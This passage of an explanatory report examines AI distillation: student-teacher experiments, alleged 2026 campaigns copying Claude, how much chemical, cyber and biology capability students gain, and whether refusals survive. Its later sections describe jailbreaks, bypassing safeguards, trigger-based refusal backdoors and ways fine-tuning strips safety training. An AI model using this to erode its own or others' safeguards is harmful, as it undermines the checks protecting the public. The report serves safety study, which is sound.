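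The team compared these students with two kinds of control. One learned from the correct answers alone, with training data in a different order from the teacher's. The other had a fake teacher that gave every answer the same probability and so provided no information.

| Task | No teacher | Best student of the real teacher | Best student of the fake teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading house numbers in photographs | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
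| Recognizing spoken commands | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Predicting the next character of Shakespeare | 57.4% | 58.3% | 57.8% |

The benefits were small, and the fake teacher helped more than the real one in two of these three tasks. Learning from spread-out probabilities seems to help partly because it discourages a model from becoming overconfident. The real teacher helped more in the Shakespeare task and when a smaller network learned to classify photographs from the large ImageNet collection. On ImageNet, the real teacher raised the smaller network's accuracy from 68.0% to 70.3%, while the fake teacher raised it to only 68.4%.

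The students copied errors more readily than correct answers. In the Shakespeare task, a student's agreement with its teacher rose by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, and by just over 2 points where it was right. Widening the student from a tenth of the teacher's width to the same width increased this effect more than fivefold for errors and about 2.4-fold for correct answers. In a further experiment, students learned a specific bad habit that the team had given their teacher.

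Some of this imbalance is unavoidable. Where the teacher is right, a model trained on the correct answers usually agrees with it already, so agreement can't rise much. Independent models make different mistakes, so agreement has much more room to grow where the teacher is wrong. A "wrong" character in the Shakespeare task may also be a sensible continuation that Shakespeare didn't write. Still, Mason-Williams and colleagues are right that a student's accuracy can hide how many of its teacher's faults it has acquired.

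These experiments are consistent with the results for R1. Mason-Williams and colleagues gave their student models the same labelled data as the teacher, so the teacher's outputs could add little. R1's traces contained worked solutions that a base model would rarely have produced by itself.

### The campaigns of 2026

If distillation can improve a model this much, it might explain how quickly some labs have caught up with their competitors. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying its model Claude through over 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from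 other firms.

The three companies allegedly used Claude for different purposes. DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning and to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would produce training data. Moonshot focused on coding, data analysis and tool use, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's own reasoning. MiniMax also focused on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

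In June, Reuters saw a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it knew of, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the US think tank SCSP, gives the figures behind the accusation.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much higher numbers. WDEZ, a US radio station, carried a news report with the total for Alibaba, and *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, gave the totals for Moonshot and DeepSeek.

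| Disclosed | Company and period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for all three companies |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | |
| June | Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | more than 3,500 at the peak |
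| September | Moonshot, May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 |
| September | DeepSeek, 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given |

The rows can't be added together because the two periods for Alibaba overlap. The September figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek also describe a different practice. According to Anthropic, both companies secretly sent their own customers' conversations to Claude, including conversations with Moonshot's chatbot Kimi, then gave the customers Claude's replies and kept those replies as training data.

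### From exchanges to ability

None of these numbers measures how much any model improved. An exchange could be a long piece of reasoning, a grade for someone else's answer or one small step in a coding task. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through about 3,500 accounts, or more than 800 per account, so software must have sent most of the requests.

Tokens are a somewhat better measure of training data than exchanges. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which puts the February totals for Moonshot and MiniMax at 150 to 400 billion tokens. The post-training data for Olmo 3 included 20 billion tokens of worked examples, so the February totals were enough to improve a model noticeably. Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. He wrote this before Anthropic reported 12.1 million exchanges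 in two weeks of July.

Even an exact token count would not show how many of the answers a company used, how much of their content its model had already learned, or how well the model would have done without them. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same base model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without, and give both versions the same reinforcement learning. The accused companies could do this, but none has published such a comparison. The closest is DeepSeek's experiment with R1, in which the teacher was DeepSeek's own model.

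Anthropic nevertheless wrote in February that the labs' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It competes with the companies it accused, and it used this claim to argue for export controls on AI chips, which it has long supported. Neither fact makes its account false, but its evidence is about who sent the requests and what they asked for, and doesn't measure what the labs' models gained.

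On 8 September, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies that Anthropic had accused. It states that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models and that distillation is the "core" of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies infer distillation's central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can collect data on a huge scale and still owe most of its progress to something else.

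Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists twelve American models that it says DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and its predecessor V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the listed models, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out later, so they could only have contributed to later updates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published for anyone to use.

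The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert had argued in August that Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3. Anthropic's September report says that one distillation case involved a model from its most capable class, Fable or Mythos. The agencies' claim is therefore possible, but the report doesn't show how much K3 benefited.

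China rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's AI development to "high-level technological self-reliance", and the ministry urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai describes US policy as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI aligned with American interests. None of these replies addresses the account data that Anthropic says it has.

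### Other explanations for the labs' progress

Analysts outside the accused companies mostly accept that the campaigns took place but disagree about their importance. Lambert doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training. His main reason is that reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of a model's performance, and a lab has to use its own model to generate most of the text for it. The labs' published research shows they are very good at reinforcement learning. He sees access to American models partly as a substitute for scarce chips, because a lab can buy answers it lacks the hardware to generate.

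The Zyphra essay makes much the same argument, and adds that American labs pay human experts billions of dollars for worked solutions. Chinese labs could hire experts too, but copying a model is cheaper. The essay's author has a stake in the question, since Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs.

Labs can also learn from each other without copying any outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers replicating leading labs' innovations as one way for labs with less computing power to keep up. Published methods can spread quickly. For example, *DAPO* improved on DeepSeek's reinforcement learning result within two months.

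Others give distillation more weight. An article in Just Security, an online law and security journal, argues that the Chinese labs' apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* (2026), want the US government to sanction the companies involved, but they call how much ability passes on "unclear and disputed" and acknowledge that the Chinese labs make genuine advances of their own.

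The gap between the two countries' best models has not closely followed the known campaigns. SCSP tracks the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The US lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. Most of the narrowing came well before the summer of 2026, when Anthropic counted most of its exchanges. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the agencies say copying had begun by late 2024. SCSP warns that benchmark scores can't separate gains due to distillation from a lab's own progress.

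Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing all access to American models would set Chinese labs back temporarily. The setback would be worst for independent companies and milder for large ones such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, which have plenty of data from their own products. American companies are already trying to block the labs' access. If they succeed, a lab that relied heavily on Claude's answers should fall behind labs that didn't.

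## How much dangerous capability does a student gain?

A student that nearly matches its teacher's mathematics scores could still be far worse than the teacher at designing a weapon or breaking into a network. The standard methods of school mathematics appear many times in any recent base model's training data, but a hazardous procedure may depend on a detail that few texts mention. The student has to guess that detail if the teacher's answers also omit it.

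Small errors also matter more in long tasks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the attack in 72% of attempts (0.99³² ≈ 0.72). A model with 95% accuracy per step completes it in only 19%, although the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Many attacks also require the model to work as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Multiple-choice tests don't measure these skills or how errors compound over many steps.

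### Measuring the gain

The distillation ratio is a poor measure of what a student gained, because it includes everything the base model could already do. The performance gap recovered leaves that out. It compares the student with the weak model it started from and with a strong model, usually the teacher:

gap recovered = (student − weak) / (strong − weak)

If the weak model scores 2.0, the strong model 4.0 and the student 2.8, the student has recovered 0.8 / 2.0 = 40% of the gap. Its distillation ratio is 0.7, but the weak model's ratio was already 0.5.

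The percentage of the gap recovered measures how much of the difference between the weak and strong models' scores the student makes up, so recovering 40% doesn't mean succeeding in 40% of attempts. If the strong model can't do a task, a student that closes the whole gap can't do it either. The figure is negative if training made the student worse, and above 100% if the student beat the strong model. When the weak and strong models score almost the same, a small improvement can produce a very large percentage.

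### Hazardous chemistry

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to eight hazardous chemistry tasks. Their main teacher was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose safeguards block such tasks, so they trained students on its answers to harmless questions. The students started from versions of open models that no longer refused requests, so their low starting scores reflected a lack of ability. The strong score came from Claude with its safeguards bypassed.

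A student based on Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap, and one based on Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7%. For comparison, the team also trained the same open models on a similar amount of chemistry textbook text, or on answers the models had written themselves. These versions gained little or got worse, so the improvement depended on Claude's answers.

The subject of those answers also mattered. Answers about the closest harmless subject recovered 33.7% of the gap, compared with 16.9% for biology and 7.4% for one other branch of chemistry. All the answers were similar in length and format, so the students had learned more than Claude's style, unlike many of the early ChatGPT imitators.

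Refusals limited what a copier could gain. A student trained on harmful answers from the same teacher, excluding any that mentioned the chemicals in the test, recovered 50.9% of the gap. Training on harmless answers recovered 33.7%, about a third less. But refusals were not the only limit, since even the harmful answers closed only half of the gap.

A better teacher made more difference than harmful data did. Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus, a newer model, raised the Llama 70B student to 71.1%. That figure is still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the student may have recovered much less of the gap to its own teacher. In the example above, 71.1% would be a score of 3.4. If the newer teacher scored 5.0, the student would have closed only 47% of that gap. Still, the same open model came much closer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet just because Anthropic had released a better Claude.

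### How far to trust the chemistry scores

Kaunismaa and colleagues used another language model as the grader. It compared each answer with reference answers, one stage of the task at a time, and gave a score from 0 to 8, where 4 meant equal quality. Experts in chemical weapons judged 120 pairs of answers on four of the eight tasks. The grader chose the same answer as the experts 88% of the time, but always choosing the longer answer would have matched them 72% of the time. The team controlled for length in all but one of its experiments, so longer answers probably don't explain the gains.

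The grader was worse at finding mistakes. The team had a model plant realistic errors in good answers, and the grader lowered the score for only about half of them. An older method, which counts technical keywords, caught 10.5%. The Llama 70B student recovered 61.5% of the gap by that method instead of 38.8%, which suggests that grading that misses more errors makes students look better.

One error can ruin a chemical procedure. If the student makes more hidden errors than Claude, its true share of the gap is below 38.8%, but these tests can't measure how far below. The tests also score written answers rather than what a person could do with them.

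The strong model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also fell short of expert quality. On harmless tasks taken from a chemistry journal, the published procedures scored 4.6, Sonnet 2.6 and Llama 0.8. A student that closed 38.8% of the gap between Llama and Sonnet would score about 1.5. Current teacher models have far more knowledge. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested a model that beat biology PhD holders on its private question set, and it reports that frontier models have since far surpassed PhD-level expertise in both biology and chemistry.

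### Cybersecurity agents

Grading is more reliable in cybersecurity because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Many tests use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag.

In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues created training data without any practice systems by having DeepSeek-V3 play both the attacker and the computer under attack. The simulated computer could see a human competitor's published solution and give hints. The team then trained Qwen3 models on 9,464 attempts that found the flag. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), the same team ran real challenges and got most of the improvement from 486 successful attempts by DeepSeek-V3 and the weaker Qwen3-Coder.

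Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used much larger models in *CyberFactory*. Their teacher was GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and their student, OpenAegis, started from a Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion weights. They tested OpenAegis on CyberGym, where a model gets a program's code and a description of a known flaw and must produce an input that triggers the flaw.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The gap recovered is calculated from the papers' scores, using DeepSeek-V3 as the strong model in the first six rows.

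| Student | Base model | Teacher | Student | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-Zero, 8 billion weights | 13.3 | 30.3 | 23.2 | 58% |
| Cyber-Zero, 14 billion | 20.1 | 30.3 | 29.1 | 88% |
| Cyber-Zero, 32 billion | 22.0 | 30.3 | 33.4 | 137% |
| CTF-Dojo, 8 billion | 13.3 | 30.3 | 18.9 | 33% |
| CTF-Dojo, 14 billion | 20.1 | 30.3 | 25.7 | 55% |
| CTF-Dojo, 32 billion | 22.0 | 30.3 | 31.9 | 119% |
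| OpenAegis, 397 billion | 29.6 | 43.3 | 58.1 | 208% |

The three largest students beat their teachers, which is possible because the researchers discarded failed attempts, so the students learned only from their teachers' successes. The students also benefited from human knowledge. Both of Zhuo's projects used competitors' published solutions to help the teacher, and Yang and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 a written procedure for analysing flaws. With that procedure, GLM-5.2 solved 46.5% of tasks in 15-minute attempts, compared with 43.3% in hour-long attempts without it. OpenAegis did not have the procedure during the test. The percentages in the last column therefore overstate what the teachers contributed.

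The students are also weaker on hard tasks than the averages suggest. Zhuo's tests contain 323 challenges, 40 of them from professional competitions. Of those 40, the 32-billion-weight base model solved 2, the teacher, DeepSeek-V3, solved 11, and the two 32-billion-weight students solved about 7 each, which closed 56% of the gap between the base model and the teacher. On the university-level challenges, the teacher was only 1.5 percentage points ahead of the base model, so the share of that gap a student recovered would mean very little.

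Zhuo and colleagues kept challenges from their tests out of the training data, but Yang and colleagues don't describe doing the same. CyberGym consists of real software flaws that programmers have since fixed, and OpenAegis was trained on flaws of the same kind, so memorized cases may explain some of its lead.

General programming skill was a poor substitute for training on attacks. *Cyber-Zero* also tested a 32-billion-weight model that other researchers had fine-tuned for software engineering. The model solved 12.7% of the challenges, while a general Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 23.2%. This may be partly because the fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to follow other kinds of instructions. A smaller model from the same family solved none of the challenges, and manual inspection found that it failed to follow basic instructions.

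DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-5.2 are open models, so anyone can run them without a provider's filters. Zhuo and colleagues avoided models from OpenAI and Anthropic because of restrictions on using their outputs for distillation. Training can also take little compute. Yang and colleagues used 256 GPUs, but *CT0* (2026), from the security company Alias Robotics, describes distilling an open model with 4 billion weights into a cybersecurity specialist in a few GPU-days on one workstation.

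### Biology

The evidence in biology is less direct, because the main tests compare finished open models rather than comparing a student with its base model. Before OpenAI published the weights of its open model gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model for misuse to see how dangerous it could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on every other test.

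Other open models were close behind the fine-tuned gpt-oss. It was about level with a Kimi model on tacit knowledge, slightly better than a version of DeepSeek-R1 on questions about laboratory protocols, and clearly ahead only in troubleshooting. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models for misuse or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated them. Someone distilling a student for biology in 2025 could therefore have started from an open model not far below o3, and would have needed a considerably stronger teacher to gain much.

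### Do models accused of copying lag in dangerous skills?

Kimi K3 may be a real-world example of a distilled student, because the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Claude Fable 5. It did well on general tests. In July, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that it typically matched or trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, but showed some brittleness that might come from tuning it to benchmarks.

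Kimi K3's cybersecurity results were much weaker. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One part, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In the other, the model tries to take over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The ExploitBench average for the leading US models comes from Shen's report, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

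| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so these results overstate what any of the models could do against a well-defended company.

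The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the contrast with K3's general scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few attacks. AISI and CAISI turned those filters off when they tested the US models, so their tests revealed abilities that copiers could rarely have seen. The chemistry experiment makes this explanation plausible, because refusals reduced that student's gain by about a third.

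GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation, although the US agencies also accuse Z.AI of distilling American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. If filters on American models were holding Z.AI back, GLM-5.2 should lag further behind in cyber ability than in overall ability.

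Timing may explain more of K3's gap. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so a model released in July could be only a few months behind and still score less than half as much. Before it tested K3, AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated network. Small errors building up over long attacks would explain the difference, but AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind.

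None of these tests shows how much of a model's cyber ability came from a teacher. CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025 and found it behind the leading US models, but nobody outside Moonshot can tell which later improvements came from Claude's answers.

### New knowledge, or better use of old knowledge?

A student might learn facts and methods its base model lacked, or it might only get better at using those the base model already had. Researchers try to tell which happened by giving both models many attempts at each problem. A base model that solves a problem in one of ten attempts on average has a 99.5% chance of solving it at least once in 50. If the student's lead disappears when both models get many attempts, the student has mostly become more reliable. If the lead remains, the student can probably solve problems that the base model can't.

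*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) made this comparison for DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student of R1. The student stayed well ahead of its base model even with many attempts, while reinforcement learning seemed limited to problems the base model could already solve. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) concludes that distillation extends what a model can do only if it brings new knowledge, which may explain the student's lead. In its experiment, a small student trained on data designed to teach ways of reasoning without adding new knowledge beat its base model when few attempts were allowed, but the base model caught up as the number increased. Better reasoning habits can still raise scores a great deal. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), training on a small number of a teacher's examples made a student more likely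 to try several approaches and to monitor its own reasoning, and the student outperformed the same base model trained with reinforcement learning instead.

On hazardous tasks, students show signs of gaining both specific facts and general skill. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested a model on four chemistry tasks before and after training it on Claude's harmless answers, each time checking 40 answers per task for a correct overall method. The share of answers with a correct method rose from 0% to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to 0% on another, and hardly changed on the other two. The rise suggests that harmless data can teach a harmful fact, but doesn't prove it, because a model that gives the correct method 5% of the time would still miss it in all 40 answers about one time in eight. When the question included the correct method, the student generally used it at least as well as the untrained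 model did, so its general skill in chemistry had improved too.

Much of what OpenAegis learned in cybersecurity was a way of working. Its base model, Qwen 3.5, almost never used the systematic search and checking steps in Yang and colleagues' written procedure, while OpenAegis used them at least about once per attempt. OpenAegis also compiled programs with a tool for detecting memory errors 1,795 times across the test, compared with 155 for the base model. Qwen 3.5 may well have learned about these techniques already, but training on the teacher's examples made their use routine.

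Sometimes the base model already contains most of the relevant information. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the DNA model Evo 2 on more influenza A sequences, and the best correlation between their probe's predictions and measured lethality in mice rose by only 5%. Evo 2 had no teacher, but a student could also gain little from distillation if its base model was trained on a lot of text about a hazardous subject.

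A student can be more dangerous than its base model just by making better use of the same knowledge, and how much more dangerous depends on how easily someone can check the answers. A hacker can run each attempt and keep the one that works, so a base model that succeeds once in 50 attempts is already useful, and a more reliable student mainly saves time. Testing a wrong chemical procedure wastes materials and could injure the person trying it. Someone who lacks the expertise to spot errors in the procedure depends much more on the first answer being right, so a more reliable student could help them considerably.

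## Do refusals and other safety training carry over to a student?

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that "illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards", but two sentences later said only that such models are "unlikely to retain" them. The announcement described the copying campaigns but reported no test of whether the accused companies' models refuse harmful requests.

The claim is clearly right about a provider's separate filters, which aren't passed on to a student and can matter a lot. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek rates the model's own safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o's, and as superior only when combined with a separate risk control system. Refusals are a harder case, because the model itself produces them and a student could learn them.

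### Where a student's refusals come from

A student trained on a teacher's solutions to a million programming problems doesn't learn from them to say "I can't help with that", because the phrase never appears in the data. Copiers who keep only correct answers also throw out any refusals they collected. If the student started as a base model with no refusal training, it will probably refuse very little.

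If the student started as a finished assistant, it already refuses some requests. But training on the teacher's solutions changes many of the weights that produce those refusals, and nothing in the data corrects the student if it starts to comply with harmful requests. Its developer can add refusals again afterwards, whatever the teacher's answers contained.

How much carries over may also depend on the copier's access to the teacher. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers trained teachers to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Students that learned from the teachers' text, which is all most outside copiers have, picked up little of this behaviour, while students that learned from the teachers' logits could pick up substantially more. One likely reason is that a sampled answer shows a refusal only when the teacher actually refuses, while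 logits can show even a small probability of refusing.

Tang and Yen (2026) found in *Imprinting* that students trained on a teacher's ordinary science answers picked up the teacher's willingness to accept human harm in business dilemmas. The training had no consistent effect on how often the students refused harmful requests.

### Losing refusals on harmless data

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much refusal a student loses when its training data are harmless. The students were assistants with 2 or 3 billion weights from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each taught by a model of 7 to 9 billion weights from the same family. They trained on about 15,000 everyday instructions with answers. The training loss gave equal weight to matching these answers and matching the teacher's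 probabilities.

Chat models normally receive text in a template with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The team trained some students on text with these markers and others on the same text without them, then tested every student with the markers, as in a normal chat service.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each student answered on two standard tests, so lower is safer. The last column covers students trained on the data set's own answers with no teacher.

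| Student and test | Before training | Distilled, no template | Distilled, chat template | Chat template, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |

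Distillation with the chat template made every student less safe on both tests. In three of the six rows, training without a teacher reduced safety slightly more, so fine-tuning in the chat format, rather than the teacher, accounts for much of the loss. The clearest exception is Llama on HarmBench, where distillation raised the figure by 27.6 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for training without a teacher.

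The team also gave the template to only one of the two models. The figures are again percentages of harmful requests answered.

| Who used the chat template | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Student and teacher | 39.8 | 51.4 |
| Student only | 13.4 | 18.3 |
| Teacher only | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| Neither | 29.8 | 19.2 |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template matters more than the teacher's outputs. The figures support this, but the difference is small. Giving the template to the student alone raised the two figures by 1.3 and 2.3 points from their starting levels, while giving it to the teacher alone changed them by −0.7 and +0.9. The large losses occurred when both models used the same format, including, for Llama, when neither used the template. A mismatch in format may have made the teacher's probabilities less useful to the student and so weakened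 the training as a whole.

The students changed internally too. Like Du and colleagues, the team found the direction in each model that separates harmful from harmless requests, and compared it before and after distillation. With the chat template, the similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama, where 1 means the direction stayed the same. Without the template, it was at least 0.97 for all three.

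Leaving out the template to protect refusals has two drawbacks. First, the students learned less. Gemma's score for matching reference answers rose from 22.4 to only 23.6 without the template, compared with 30.2 with it. Second, the protection depended on how the user formatted the request. When the team tested the Gemma student without the markers, it answered 41.0% of the SORRY-Bench requests, about twice the original model's 19.9%. A company that runs the student on its own servers can enforce the safer format, but anyone who has the weights can leave the markers out.

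### How R1's students handle harmful requests

The students that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the best-studied real example, answer many undisguised harmful requests. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) put 50 harmful questions to three of them in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. The 7-billion-weight Qwen student answered 60%, the 8-billion-weight Llama student 46%, and the 32-billion-weight Qwen student 36%.

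These figures alone don't show whether distillation made the students less safe. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the largest student with Llama 3.3 70B, the model it started from. The table shows how often each model responded safely. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1's 70B student | R1 |
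|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 17.9% | 25.4% | 26.1% |

The student resisted jailbreaks better than Llama did, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation reduced safety in all their tests. On every test, the student's score moved from Llama's toward R1's. The student may therefore have learned some of R1's safety habits, good and bad, as well as losing some of Llama's. R1 was a weak model to learn refusals from. OpenAI's o3-mini did better, responding safely to 80.9% of the cyberattack requests.

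The student's harmful answers were also more useful to an attacker than Llama's, which a count of refusals would not show. A language model graded the student's skill at manipulating people in the phishing conversations at 1.96 out of 5, compared with 1.61 for Llama.

Tests in Chinese gave a milder result. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared all six students with the ordinary assistant versions of the models they were built on. On average, the students refused 59.4% of risky questions, compared with 60.7% for the assistant versions, and gave harmful answers to 3.1%, compared with 5.6%. They also gave responsible explanations less often, at a rate of 50.7% compared with 55.6%. Many of the questions concern discrimination and social values, so the results are only weak evidence of how the students handle questions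 about weapons or cyberattacks.

Some of these comparisons do not show the same model before and after distillation. According to *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), DeepSeek built its students with 14 and 32 billion weights from Qwen base models, not from the assistant versions. The 32-billion-weight student refused 62.9% of the Chinese questions, and the assistant version refused 63.7%. If the base model had little refusal training, the student probably learned most of its refusals from R1's answers. Some could also have come from pretraining text, and testing the base model would help settle this.

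The same paper reports a much larger loss in the 70-billion-weight student. Under an attack that adds text to the end of a prompt, the student complied with 58.6% of harmful requests, compared with 7.9% for the Llama model. The paper names Llama 3.1 as the starting model, but the two previous studies name Llama 3.3, so part of the difference might come from comparing the student with the wrong version of Llama.

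Students may also imitate the form of a teacher's refusals without learning the judgment behind them. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined a Llama student of R1 with 8 billion weights. For some requests, the first sentence of its reasoning determined whether it would refuse, and opening sentences with similar meanings led to opposite outcomes. A Qwen student of R1 showed the same patterns, but in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the decision developed more gradually over the reasoning trace. The researchers suggest that copying traces may have taught the students to sound as if they were deliberating, but didn't test this explanation against others.

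### Distilling refusals on purpose

A developer can train a student to refuse by using refusals collected from a teacher, but this works less reliably than one might expect. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three open assistants on its replies. They tested the students on other harmful prompts, some in languages missing from the training data. The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of these test prompts.

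| Student | Unsafe answers before | After all replies | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students became less safe after training on the full set, although the change for Llama was not statistically significant. About a third of o1-mini's replies were borderline cases that discussed a sensitive subject without saying anything harmful. A student could easily learn from these to discuss such subjects without learning where to stop. Training without the borderline replies made Llama and Qwen safer than before training, but Gemma still gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as it had originally. Mathematics scores fell with either data set. Llama's, for example, fell from 70.4% to 62.6% with all replies and to 61.5% with simple refusals.

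Reasoning models have a similar problem with the text that precedes a refusal. Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained R1's students on 1,000 more of R1's answers to harmful requests, all approved by a safety classifier, plus 100 answers to harmless ones. They tested each student on direct harmful questions and two kinds of jailbreak. The 7-billion-weight student's average rate of harmful answers fell only from 63.3% to 38.0%.

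The cause was a kind of hesitation that the classifier had missed. In many of the approved traces, R1 rejected the harmful request but considered going along with the role-play or other framing around it. Removing only the other examples with risky reasoning made no difference, but in a smaller experiment, removing these traces as well cut the rate of harmful answers from 45% to 21%.

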